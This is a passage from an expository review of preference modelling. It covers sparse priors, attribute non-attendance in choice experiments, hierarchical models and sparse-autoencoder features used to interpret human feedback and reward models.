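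The method was tested on 20 problems of picking the better of two items, with 50 pairs for training and 1,000 random splits of the data. As λ grew, ridge regression became less accurate, while the models with either rule as the prior stayed accurate at every λ. A prior made by shuffling the weights of an ordinary regression did badly, so a non-zero centre wasn't enough on its own. The pattern was the same for classifying breast tumours from nine features. In simulated brain scans, where the aim was to estimate the weights, shrinking towards a simplified model at a moderate λ gave smaller errors than either the simplified or the full model alone.

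The advantage is mainly protection against a λ that is far too large. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that ridge regression may not often have this problem in practice, and an analyst who tunes λ by cross-validation would normally avoid it. The test problems also concern facts about the items rather than anyone's preferences. The squared penalty gives no exact zeros, and tallying assumes the opposite of sparsity because it counts every feature equally.

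Replacing the squares with |θⱼ − θ⁰ⱼ| combines the idea with an L1 penalty. The estimate then equals θ⁰ⱼ exactly unless the choices provide enough evidence against it. If θ⁰ held the average weights of many tenants, a zero difference for rent would mean that a person cares about rent as much as the average tenant does, rather than not at all.

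## Do people use only a few features, and do they use the same ones?

In surveys, the typical person seems to use about half or more of the features, and different people use different ones. This gives some support for a sparse prior on each person's weights, but much less for a sparse prior on one set of weights shared by everyone. The evidence comes mainly from *choice experiments*, in which people repeatedly choose between invented options such as meals or fishing trips. Choice modellers call ignoring a feature *attribute non-attendance*.

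Estimates of how many people ignore some features vary widely. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites a review by Petrolia and Hwang of 32 articles from 2008 to 2023. On average, 47 percent of people used every feature, but the share ranged from 6 to 100 percent between articles. The share who ignored the cost averaged 30 percent and ranged from 0 to 78 percent. The people surely differ between surveys, but the methods used to produce these estimates also differ.

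### Asking people, modelling their choices and tracking their eyes

The simplest way to find out which features people ignored is to ask them, either after each choice or at the end of the survey. The analyst can then set the weights on those features to zero. Lew and Whitehead's *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments* describes a transport study by Hess and Hensher that tested whether these weights really are zero by estimating them separately for people who said they had ignored a feature. Their weights were generally smaller than other people's, but not zero. Some people who say they ignored a feature probably mean that it mattered little, or that they ignored it only some of the time.

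Other researchers infer which features people ignored from the choices alone, usually with a *latent-class model*. Each class has its own set of zero-weight features, and the model estimates what share of people belongs to each class. In the usual version, a feature has the same weight in every class that uses it.

In *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to the answers of 1,432 Australians. Each person chose 21 times between two states of health, described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The researchers used four methods to build the pairs, and made two surveys with each method. When all five features could differ within a pair, the model put only 22 to 28 percent of people in the class that used all five. When two of the five were the same in each pair, that share was 28 to 54 percent.

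Response times partly support this classification. People classified as ignoring everything spent a median of 3.2 minutes on the choices, compared with 6.3 minutes for those classified as using everything. But 56 percent of the first group said they had considered the whole description.

Eye-tracking suggests that people ignore far fewer features. In *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments*, Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2015) found that most people looked at most features most of the time, and that the features people said they had used often didn't match the ones they had looked at. In *Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper (2018) combined eye-tracking with a model of the choices, using data on 59 students choosing coffee makers and 70 choosing laptops, with six features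 each. Every student looked at every feature at some point, but the model indicated that most used only three features of the coffee makers and four of the laptops.

People can look at a feature without using it. A student may read the brand name and decide that it doesn't matter. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a feature was ignored, because some features take only a glance. In a study of coffee with sustainability labels, Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues (2018) found that people did ignore some of the labels they had hardly looked at, but that price affected choices even when the eye-tracker suggested that people had ignored it. The results also depend on how much looking researchers count as attention. Some studies require two fixations (moments when the eye rests on something), and others require a minimum share of the viewing time.

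Some of the highest estimates of how many people ignore features have little to do with sparsity. Hindsley and colleagues reanalysed two surveys with a model that has only two classes, one that uses every feature and one that uses none. The model put in the second class about a quarter of the 906 people in a survey about restoring a Florida bay, and 45 percent of the 485 anglers in a survey about charter fishing trips. A person who uses no features chooses at random, so these shares may measure carelessness, or tastes that the model doesn't fit. They don't show whether the other people used two features or all of them.

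The surveys also make it easy for people to use most of the features, because they typically offer only four to six, which a researcher picked as likely to matter. Using three of six features is much less sparse than using ten of 1,000.

### What a weight near zero can mean

If a tenant's estimated weight on a flat's energy rating is close to zero, the tenant may be indifferent to the rating. Or the tenant may care about heating bills but never have read that line of the listing, in which case printing it in bold could change the weight. Or the flats may all have had nearly the same rating, so it could hardly have affected the tenant's choices.

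An estimated weight of zero doesn't show that a person is indifferent to a feature, even if the feature varied, because it may have varied too little. If a tenant's weight on rent is −1 per €100 and the rents in a survey differ by at most €10, rent changes utility by at most 0.1, and a penalised estimate of the weight from 20 choices will usually be zero. An analyst who took that zero for indifference would predict that the tenant doesn't mind a €300 rent increase.

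Asking people why they ignored a feature helps to separate indifference from inattention. Alemu, Morkbak and colleagues (2013) did this in *Attending to the Reasons for Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments*. Some people placed no value on the feature, so a weight of zero was correct. Others said they had ignored it to simplify the choices, but their choices showed that they hadn't ignored it completely.

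Latent-class models can also assign a weight of zero to someone whose true weight is small. Suppose a model allows only two weights on balconies, 0 and 1, and a tenant's true weight is 0.3. The tenant picks the flat with a balcony 57 percent of the time. Twenty choices at that rate are about 2.5 times as probable under a weight of 0 as under a weight of 1, so the model will tend to classify this tenant as ignoring balconies.

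Letting the non-zero weights differ between people reduces this error. When Yegoryan and colleagues did so, the estimated share of students who used the price of a coffee maker rose to 100 percent. Hess and colleagues found the same tendency in three other data sets, according to Lew and Whitehead. Models that give the same weight to everyone who uses a feature therefore probably overestimate how often people ignore features. Jiang and colleagues used such a model, and they say their results may be upper limits.

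### When ignoring a feature pays

*Rational inattention*, a theory that Christopher Sims introduced in macroeconomics in 2003, treats ignoring as a decision. Working out a feature takes effort, and the effort is worthwhile only if the answer could change the choice. Turlo, Fina and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention*, apply the theory to options with several features. They divide these into simple features, which people take in at no cost, and complex ones. A person sees the simple features, forms expectations about the complex ones, and then decides how much to find out so as to maximise

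expected utility − c · (information gained),

where c is the cost of a unit of information. The information gained is the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured with natural logarithms.

Their example is a car with a list price that is easy to read and a discount whose conditions are hard to work out. Suppose the discount is €2,000 and applies with probability one half. Measure utility in thousands of euros and let c be 1. Finding out for certain whether the discount applies then costs log 2, or about €690 worth of effort. What the buyer should do depends on the list price:

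- If the list price is €500 more than the car is worth to the buyer, the best strategy is to buy without checking. The expected discount of €1,000 more than covers the difference.
- If it is €1,500 more, the buyer should walk away without checking.
- If it is €1,000 more, it pays to check, though not thoroughly. The buyer purchases the car with probability 0.73 if the discount applies and 0.27 if it doesn't.

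Checking is worthwhile only when the gap is between about €570 and €1,430. Halving c widens the range to about €340 to €1,660. A survey whose list prices all lie outside the range would yield a weight of exactly zero for the discount, although €2,000 is worth the same to this buyer at every list price. An analyst who used that weight to predict sales at a different list price could be badly wrong.

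This is also a problem for the prior, which assumes that a person's zeros stay in the same places from one choice to the next. Under rational inattention, the set of features a person uses can change whenever the options do. Turlo and colleagues illustrate the theory with simulations, so they don't show that people follow it, but some indirect evidence suggests that they do. Lew and Whitehead report a study by Hensher in which people said they had ignored more features when the choices were more complex. Jiang and colleagues found that a larger share of people used every feature when two features were made equal, which also fits the theory. However, under three of the four methods, the share who ignored every feature rose too, which is harder to explain by the choices being easier.

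### Why pooled weights can hide sparse ones

Even if every person's weights are sparse, one set of weights fitted to everybody's choices may not be. Suppose half of all tenants care about a short commute, light and a high floor. The other half care about quiet, a balcony and a *low* floor. Each tenant uses three of five features. In a survey where the two flats in each pair differ in one feature, the weights are:

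| Feature | First half | Second half | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short commute | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Quiet | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Balcony | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| High floor | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Half of the tenants pick the flat with the shorter commute with probability 0.73, and the other half with probability 0.5. The average is 0.62, which corresponds to a weight of 0.47. Half pick the flat on the higher floor with probability 0.73 and the other half with probability 0.27, which average to 0.5 and give a weight of zero. The pooled weights are therefore small for four features and zero for the floor, even though the floor is the only feature that every tenant uses and no tenant has a weight of 0.47 on any feature.

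Neither more choices nor an L1 penalty will fix this. With enough data, the penalised fit keeps the other four features and drops floor height. The pooled weights correctly predict that half of all tenants will take the higher flat, which may be all that a landlord needs, but they can't help decide whether to recommend a higher or lower flat to a particular tenant. A reward model that pools the judgments of many annotators can go wrong in the same way.

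In one of the eight surveys by Jiang and colleagues, different people really do seem to use different features. The model found nine classes of people. About 14 percent of people used only anxiety, 9 percent only self-care and 4 percent only mobility, while a quarter used everything. Across the classes, people used an average of 2.6 of the five features, but 47 to 56 percent of people used each feature, so none could be dropped for everyone. The model probably exaggerates how much people ignored, but this doesn't explain why they would appear to ignore different features.

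People may also disagree about whether some features are good or bad. Yegoryan and colleagues fitted a model to the coffee-maker choices that assumes tastes follow a bell curve and nobody ignores any feature. Under this model, in three of nine comparisons, such as plastic against aluminium, some students would have paid extra for one option and some for the other. Hardly anybody prefers a higher price, so opposite preferences cancelling out is less of a worry for price.

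### Letting each person have their own zeros

Few people answer enough questions for us to infer even their strong preferences reliably from their choices alone. Most models therefore estimate each person's weights together with the distribution of weights across people.

Latent classes do this, but K features need 2^K classes, one for each combination of zero and non-zero weights. Six features need 64 classes, and 20 need more than a million. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *Heterogeneous variable selection in nonlinear panel data models*, cite a study by Hensher, Collins and Greene in which estimation took over 100 hours with 588 people, 16 choices per person and only four features that people could ignore. The model also let tastes vary within each class, and the program had to average over that variation by simulation.

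Jiang and colleagues added the 32 classes in stages instead of fitting them all at once. They started with the class of people who used every feature and the classes that ignored one, dropped any class with less than 5 percent of people, added the classes that ignored two features, and so on. This is practical, but it loses rare combinations, and the result may depend on the order in which classes are added.

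Another shortcut assumes that people ignore each feature independently of the others, so the model needs only K probabilities instead of 2^K − 1. The health survey suggests this is a poor assumption. If people in the survey with nine classes ignored features independently, about 4 percent would use all five and 2 percent would use none. The estimated shares were 25 and 8.5 percent. Some people are probably careful and others careless, so a person who ignores one feature is more likely to ignore others.

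Gilbride, Allenby and Brazell (2006), in *Models for Heterogeneous Variable Selection*, replaced the classes with a switch for every weight. For person i and feature j, the weight is

θᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ · vᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 with probability wⱼ and 0 otherwise, and each person's values vᵢⱼ come from a multivariate normal distribution. This is a spike-and-slab prior with separate switches for each person. The model estimates wⱼ, the share of people who use feature j. It still assumes that the switches are independent, and according to Castelein and colleagues, the original sampling method computes all 2^K combinations at every step.

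Castelein and colleagues update one feature at a time, calculating once with its switch on and once with it off. For 20 features, this takes 40 calculations per person instead of 1,048,576. They say the method works well for up to 50 or 100 features. They also replace the single normal distribution with a mixture of several, and estimate how many from the data. A single normal distribution fits badly if most people care moderately about a feature and a few care enormously.

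The first test of the new model used simulated data, with 1,000 people who each made 20 choices between three options with three features. On average, 10 percent of the true weights were zero. The new model put 7 percent of weights at zero. A version with a single bell curve matched the true share of 10 percent, but it got the shape of tastes wrong and predicted new choices worse than the new model in all 100 repetitions. A mixture without switches spread the zero weights over a range around zero.

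The estimated shares weren't always close to the true ones. In a simulation where tastes followed a single bell curve, 5 percent of people ignored the third feature, but both models with switches estimated 18 percent. When nobody ignored anything, the new model wrongly gave 1 to 3 percent of people a weight of zero.

Castelein and colleagues then used data from a Dutch survey in which people chose 18 times between two meals. One group of about 1,200 people saw four features, including a plain statement of whether the meal was healthy. Two other groups of similar size saw calories, saturated fat and sodium instead, and only one of them received information on what amounts are healthy. The model estimated these shares of people ignoring each feature:

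| Feature | Four features | Six, with health information | Six, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 13% | 25% | 37% |
| Cooking time | 33% | 51% | 61% |
| Taste | 16% | 20% | 25% |
| Health | 4% | – | – |
| Calories | – | 11% | 19% |
| Saturated fat | – | 12% | 14% |
| Sodium | – | 36% | 26% |

People's dislike of long cooking times shouldn't depend on how a survey describes health. The increase from 33 to 51 or 61 percent therefore looks more like inattention than indifference, and it fits the idea that people ignore more when there is more to process. The estimates are quite uncertain, though, and the 95 percent interval for price in the first group runs from 4 to 21 percent.

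The assumed shape of the distribution of tastes matters even more. Averaged over the features in the first group, the new model put 17 percent of weights at zero, while the version with a single bell curve put 31 percent at zero. The shares were 26 and 54 percent in the second group, and 33 and 58 percent in the third. Depending on the assumed shape, one could conclude from the same choices that people ignore about a quarter of the features or more than half.

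Predictions of held-out choices leave it unclear whether some weights are exactly zero or just small. Castelein and colleagues held out two choices per person and compared their model with the mixture that has no switches. In the first group, the switches barely improved the log-likelihood, by 1.1 over roughly 2,400 choices. The improvement was 0.9 in the second group and 6.4 in the third. There is reasonably good evidence for exact zeros only in the third group, which had the most to work out with the least help.

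### How other people's choices help

Allenby and Rossi, in *Hierarchical Bayes*, describe how hierarchical models compensate for having only a few choices from each person by combining that person's answers with the distribution of preferences across everyone.

Suppose a tenant sees ten pairs of flats that differ only in the balcony, and takes the balcony seven times. For simplicity, suppose also that a tenant's weight on balconies is either 0 or 1.5. These choices are only about 1.5 times as probable with a weight of 1.5 as with a weight of 0, so they are weak evidence on their own. If 30 percent of tenants care about balconies, the probability that this one does is 0.39, and the best guess for the weight is 0.59. If 90 percent care, the same choices raise the probability to 0.93 and the best guess to 1.40.

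The model can estimate the share of tenants who care about balconies even though no single tenant's answers are decisive. Tenants who ignore balconies choose them about five times out of ten, and those who care choose them about eight times, so the number of tenants near each value in a group of 1,000 indicates the size of each group. Using this estimate to interpret each tenant's answers makes an unusual person look more typical than they are. In a city where 90 percent of people want a balcony, the model may need many more answers to identify a tenant who ignores them.

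The models are much better at estimating how many people ignore a feature than at identifying who they are. In the first simulation by Castelein and colleagues, which had just three features and 20 choices per person, the model's average estimated probability of a zero weight was only 24 percent for people who truly ignored a feature, compared with 6 percent for people who used it.

When Yegoryan and colleagues added the eye-tracking data to their model, the most probable set of features changed for 47 percent of the students choosing coffee makers and 67 percent of those choosing laptops. The fit improved, so the new sets are probably closer to the truth. But because the sets changed for so many students, an analyst shouldn't use a dozen choices alone to tell any one of them which features they ignore.

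## What if the relevant features are not known in advance?

Analysts can learn a list of features from the options, or ask a language model to propose one, and then estimate a weight for each feature. This works reasonably well for texts. In one study, 32 learned features gave about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. But it is uncertain what a learned feature measures, so its weight is harder to interpret than the weight on a feature such as rent.

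When people choose between flats, somebody decides which features to measure. When they choose between two answers to a question, those features are usually replaced by an *embedding*, a list of perhaps 1,536 numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Embeddings are dense, meaning that nearly all of these numbers are non-zero.

### Sparse in one basis, dense in another

The *basis* is the set of axes along which the features are measured. In the first section, we changed the basis by replacing rent and commuting time with their sum and difference, which turned one non-zero weight into two. The effect is much larger with many features. Suppose a person cares about just one of 1,536 features, with a weight of 1. If we rotate the axes at random and rotate the weights with them, all utilities and choice probabilities stay the same. But nearly all 1,536 weights are now non-zero, with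 an average size of about 0.02. Their absolute values sum to about 31 instead of 1, so the L1 penalty is about 31 times as large for the same preferences.

Rotating the features doesn't change a ridge penalty, because rotation preserves the sum of squared weights. Using a Laplace prior thus assumes that the weights are sparse along these particular axes, while using a Gaussian prior with equal variances doesn't. There is rarely any reason to assume this for an embedding, and Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to choose a prior for weights on a neural network's embedding. An L1 penalty may still improve predictions, as it did on the last layer of Yao and colleagues' reward models, but the entries it selects may not be what people care about.

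Anyone's weights are also sparse in some basis. If the first axis points along the weight vector θ, the person has one non-zero weight, whatever their tastes. That feature is just their utility, so it explains nothing. A basis is informative if it makes many people's weights sparse at once, or if it comes from something other than the choices it is meant to explain.

### Inferring hidden features from choices alone

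An early method treated the features as unknowns, like the weights. Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen (2006), in *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features*, inferred both from nothing but people's choices. Instead of the logit model they used *elimination by aspects*, a model associated with the psychologist Amos Tversky. Each option either has or lacks each feature, and every weight is positive. The person picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to its weight, rules out the options that lack it, and repeats this until one option is left. For two options this gives

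P(A over B) = a / (a + b),

where a is the total weight of the features that A has and B lacks, and b is the total weight of those that B has and A lacks. If two flats are both bright, but A has a balcony with a weight of 2 and B has a lift with a weight of 1, the person picks A two times out of three. Brightness cancels. If no two options share a feature, the formula is the original Bradley–Terry model.

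The prior on the features is the *Indian buffet process*, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced. It allows infinitely many possible features but gives each option only a few. The name comes from a story in which options are diners and features are dishes:

- The first option gets a random number of features, α on average.
- Option number i gets each existing feature with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier options that have it.
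- It then gets some new features of its own, α/i on average.

On average, each option has α features, and N options have α · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) different features between them. With α = 3, that is about 16 features for 100 flats and 22 for 1,000. The table of which option has which feature is sparse. The prior on each weight has density exp(−w), the positive half of a Laplace prior with b = 1. Görür and colleagues sampled from the posterior, so none of the sampled weights were exactly zero.

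The sampler repeatedly goes through the table. For each option and feature, it computes how probable the choices would be if the option had the feature and if it didn't, combines these probabilities with the prior, and draws a new entry. It also proposes features that no other option has, and adjusts the weights.

Görür and colleagues tested this on an example of Tversky's with four trips: Paris, Rome, and each of them with a small bonus. A person always takes Paris with the bonus over plain Paris, but the bonus barely affects the choice between the two cities. The logit model can't fit this, because a bonus that raises utility enough to decide the first choice must also decide between Paris with the bonus and plain Rome. From 100 simulated choices for each pair of trips, the sampler correctly inferred that the two Paris trips share a feature and so do the two Rome trips.

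However, it represented the bonus as two separate features with similar weights. More comparisons between pairs of these trips would not correct this. Let each city have weight w and the bonus weight c. Paris with the bonus beats plain Rome with probability (w + c)/(2w + c), whether the bonus is one shared feature or two separate ones. It beats Rome with the bonus half the time, either because the shared bonus cancels or because two equal bonuses balance. The choices therefore leave both the features and their weights undetermined. Görür and colleagues also warn that larger sets of options may give features that are hard to interpret.

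The method also can't infer much about a new option, because nobody has yet compared it with anything. *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (Miller, Griffiths and Jordan, 2012) partly addresses this by using a known tree of how the options are related. Each feature is absent at the root and may switch on along any branch, and every option below that point then has it. Closely related options therefore tend to share features, and Miller and colleagues found that this improved a model of human choice. Most texts don't come with such a tree, but a computer can read the words in any of them.

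### Learning features from how texts differ

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that represents a dense list of numbers as a few active features from a learned list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find what people prefer in seven datasets of comparisons, most of them between language models' answers. The method has three steps.

The first is to learn the features. For each pair of answers, subtract the second answer's embedding from the first's to get a difference e, here a list of 1,536 numbers. The autoencoder computes

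z = We + b, with all but the largest entries set to zero,

and then tries to rebuild e from z. Training adjusts the network to make the squared error of the rebuilt e as small as possible. They used 32 features and kept about four active in an average pair. The entries of z have signs, so a positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature and a negative value means that the second does. Part of the training loss asks the first eight features to rebuild e without the other 24, which encourages a mixture of broad and narrow features.

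The limit on active features fixes the axes. An ordinary autoencoder could rebuild e equally well if its 32 features were rotated. When only four features can be active, most rotations would ruin the reconstruction because they would spread each difference over all 32. The network needs no information about which answer people chose.

Next, to label each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature has a large value and describes what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times with different examples. Another language model then takes 300 new pairs and marks which answer fits each description better. A description's *fidelity* is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues kept the description with the highest fidelity for each feature, and dropped the feature if the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

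Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to people's choices:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γ · difference in length).

They fitted this separately for each feature, controlling for length because people often favour longer answers. The features are sparse, with about four of 32 active in each pair, but nothing pushes the weights βⱼ towards zero. A feature that is active in few pairs can still have a large weight.

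When the weights are fitted separately, a feature's weight can also include the effects of features correlated with it. In the earlier example, a person cared equally about light and quiet but not about the floor, and higher flats were brighter and quieter. Separate regressions would give the floor a weight of about 1.1 and light and quiet only 0.85 each. Movva and colleagues checked for overlap by putting the ten strongest features of each dataset into one regression. Across the five datasets, 47 of the 50 features stayed significant, so few were just copies of others. This check doesn't rule out a cause that is missing from the list, and they say the weights describe correlations.

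### How much the learned features explain

To test the features' predictions, Movva and colleagues put all 32 into one regression. They compared it with a regression on the whole embedding and with a fine-tuned reward model, which reads the full text. The measure is *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first answer won than to one in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the five datasets they analysed most closely:

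| Dataset | 32 features | Whole embedding | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

Only about a third of the average gap between the features and the reward model comes from reducing the embedding's 1,536 numbers to 32 features. The rest is also present with the full embedding, which leaves out the question and may not record whether an answer is correct. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the features do little better than guessing, so an analyst should not expect the feature weights to explain most choices there.

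In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, the largest effect was a dislike of refusals. At equal length, the first answer's predicted win rate was 31 percentage points lower when it refused than when the second answer did, so a refusing answer wins roughly 35 percent of the time. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest values for the refusal feature and found that the refusals were often correct and the preferred answers unsafe.

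They then reversed people's choices in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was largest and trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent, and its other scores hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the feature picks out the comparisons responsible for the unsafe behaviour.

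Another large weight is easy to misread. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. The annotators are unlikely to have been hostile to the environment, since three quarters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

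The method can also give each annotator their own weights. Movva and colleagues assumed that each feature's weight is normally distributed across annotators, and estimated the mean and standard deviation. Annotators disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42, and an estimated 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs. Learning just this weight from 16 of a person's conversations, with the prior centred on the average, raised the AUC on that person's other choices by up to 1.1 percent. The gain is small, but a developer can personalise formatting this way without also personalising politics. The dataset had too few choices per person to estimate many such weights at once.

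Learning and labelling the features requires no human choices, so a developer can do both before paying annotators. This shows which features vary between the answers, and only those could get a weight. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. But PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

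### Reward models built on autoencoder features

An autoencoder can also be part of the reward model itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a model, SARM, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained an autoencoder on a language model's internal activity halfway through its layers, using 50 million passages of web text. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any one answer. They then discarded the later layers, froze the autoencoder, and trained the earlier layers and one weight per feature on 80,000 comparisons, with no sparsity penalty on the weights. The reward is the weighted sum of the active features.

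SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1, 72.2 for a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and 71.8 for a reward model from the group behind the training data. These results show that a readable reward model can be competitive, but they don't show that the autoencoder improved the score, because the baselines differ from SARM in size, training or both. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a random layer of the same size replaced the autoencoder, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the most useful comparison, which would be with an ordinary reward head on the same half of the language model.

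They also changed the weight of a single safety-related feature. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of all other scores stayed nearly the same. An ordinary reward model has no comparable weight to adjust.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses existing autoencoders and trains far fewer parameters. It first records how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected answers, then keeps the 128 features with the largest excess in preferred answers and the 128 with the largest excess in rejected ones. If a feature is coded as 1 when active and 0 otherwise, this excess is proportional to the feature's surplus when all the weights are zero. The selection therefore favours the features that tend to enter first under an L1 penalty. Like separate regressions, it can rank a feature like the floor above the ones people care about.

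Each selected feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal activity. SparseRM measures how far an answer lies along each of the 256 directions, and a small neural network turns these measurements into a score. This is no longer a weighted sum, so no single preference weight belongs to a feature. The accuracies with Gemma-2-9B, the language model used for the main tests, were:

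| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Autoencoder's feature values | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| All internal activity | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Selecting directions helped by at most three points over choosing them at random, and using all the internal activity worked just as well. SparseRM also beat most of the conventional reward models that Liu, Li and colleagues trained on the same data, while training under 1 percent as many parameters. But the version that used all the internal activity shared this advantage, so the advantage doesn't come from sparse features.

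Liu, Li and colleagues argue that the selected directions hold up better on new kinds of text. When they used each reward model to filter training data for a language model, the final accuracy on SafeRLHF was 79.9 percent with SparseRM and 78.7 percent with the version that used everything. The gaps on the other two datasets were 0.9 and 0.3 points. All three gaps favour SparseRM, but the evidence is weak because chance can easily move an accuracy near 80 percent by a point on 1,000 test pairs.

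### Asking a language model for the features

Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that language models are good at giving sensible reasons for a choice. So they ask a language model why someone might pick each option in many pairs, then have it condense the reasons into a short list of named dimensions. They used 10 dimensions for moral dilemmas and films, and 15 for wines and language-model answers. The film dimensions include emotional depth, action intensity and humour.

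To score the options on each named dimension, the language model compares many pairs of options and judges which one in each pair has more of that dimension. A Bradley–Terry model turns these judgments into a score for each option. Ridge regression then finds the direction in a 4,096-number embedding that best predicts the scores. A new film can then be scored on every dimension from its embedding alone.

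To learn a person's weights, the method fits a logit model to their choices using only these dimensions. It minimises

−ℓ(θ) + (λ/2) · Σₖ θₖ² + (μ/2) · Σₖ (θₖ − θ⁰ₖ)².

The middle term is a Gaussian prior, so all ten weights are normally non-zero. They become thousands of small weights when translated back to the embedding. The model is simpler only because it is restricted to ten dimensions before anyone makes a choice, and this restriction makes it possible to learn something from 20 choices per person.

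The last term lets people correct the model. After each choice, the interface showed what the choice seemed to imply about three dimensions, for example that the person likes emotional depth. One group could confirm or remove each inference, while another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The corrections determine θ⁰, the centre of a second Gaussian prior. For a third group, which gave no corrections, μ was zero.

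Two preregistered experiments tested the method, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on films. The table shows the gain in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points. The first row compares the named dimensions with ten random ones, and the other rows show how much corrections improved accuracy over the named dimensions alone.

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
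| Named instead of random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing inferences on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant except the one for removing inferences about films. The corrections helped most after only a few choices, when the choices provided the least evidence.

Random dimensions are a weak baseline, though. *Principal component analysis* is a stronger one. It finds the ten directions along which the options vary most and needs no language model. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these directions did for moral dilemmas, but only about equally well for films. So for films, the main benefit of named dimensions is that people can read and correct them.

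People's approval is also a poor guide to accuracy. Those who removed inferences about films from their taste profiles clearly preferred the corrected versions, even though these predicted their choices no better. And showing people a list of the dimensions may draw their attention to them, so later choices may reflect the list as well as their own tastes.

A language model can only propose reasons it thinks of. The 15 dimensions it proposed for language-model answers captured 6 percent of the variation between them, while ten dimensions captured 15 percent of the variation between moral dilemmas. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test the language-model answers on people. Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder with Inverse Constitutional AI, which also asks a language model to propose principles, but shows it pairs for which the choices are known. The principles Inverse Constitutional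 AI produced for LMArena included neither the preference for unsafe answers nor the one for headings and lists. A language model's suggestions alone are therefore probably not enough for an analyst who wants to discover surprising preferences.

### Can the discovered features be trusted?

An autoencoder's objective isn't convex, so training it twice from different random starting points can give different features. If "refuses the request" were one feature in the first run and part of three features in the second, its weight would change even though the choices were the same. Movva and colleagues trained twice on HH-RLHF and matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run. The examples they print match well. In one, a feature for asking for details instead of giving advice is paired with a feature for asking clarifying questions.

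This is reassuring but not a strict test. They report only a few matches from one dataset, and every feature has some nearest neighbour. In a similar check with a different embedding, a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action matched one for brief answers without specific information. People could dislike the first because it is cautious and the second because it is unhelpful. Correlating the two features' values on the same pairs would show whether they measure the same thing.

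The analyst also chooses the number of features. With 32 features, the autoencoder for Community Alignment found 24 distinct ones, and with 128 it found 72. Across the datasets, the larger lists didn't predict choices any better. The number of features with non-zero weights is therefore a poor measure of how many things people care about, because a finer list can split one concern into several.

The results above give little reason to choose an autoencoder over simpler methods for prediction alone. Its advantage is that people can understand its features. When Movva and colleagues replaced it with principal components and labelled them the same way, an average of only 4.9 of 32 features got a description with significant fidelity, compared with 19.6 for the autoencoder. The 32 embedding entries that varied most did better than the principal components, with 12.7, so single entries of an embedding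 can be meaningful.

The labels are the weakest part of the method. The autoencoder's average fidelity was 0.33, so a description typically accounts for about a ninth of the variation in its feature. With 300 test pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 counts as significant, even though it accounts for only 3 percent of the variation. Zhang and colleagues print three texts to illustrate a SARM feature labeled "ethical considerations", but one of them is an ordinary offer to answer further questions. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the features match human concepts.

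Independent checks support the labels to some extent. In Community Alignment, some annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60 percent of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33 percent for four random inactive features. Three outside researchers also rated all 47 of the strongest features as interpretable and 41 as helpful, though a clear description can still be inaccurate.

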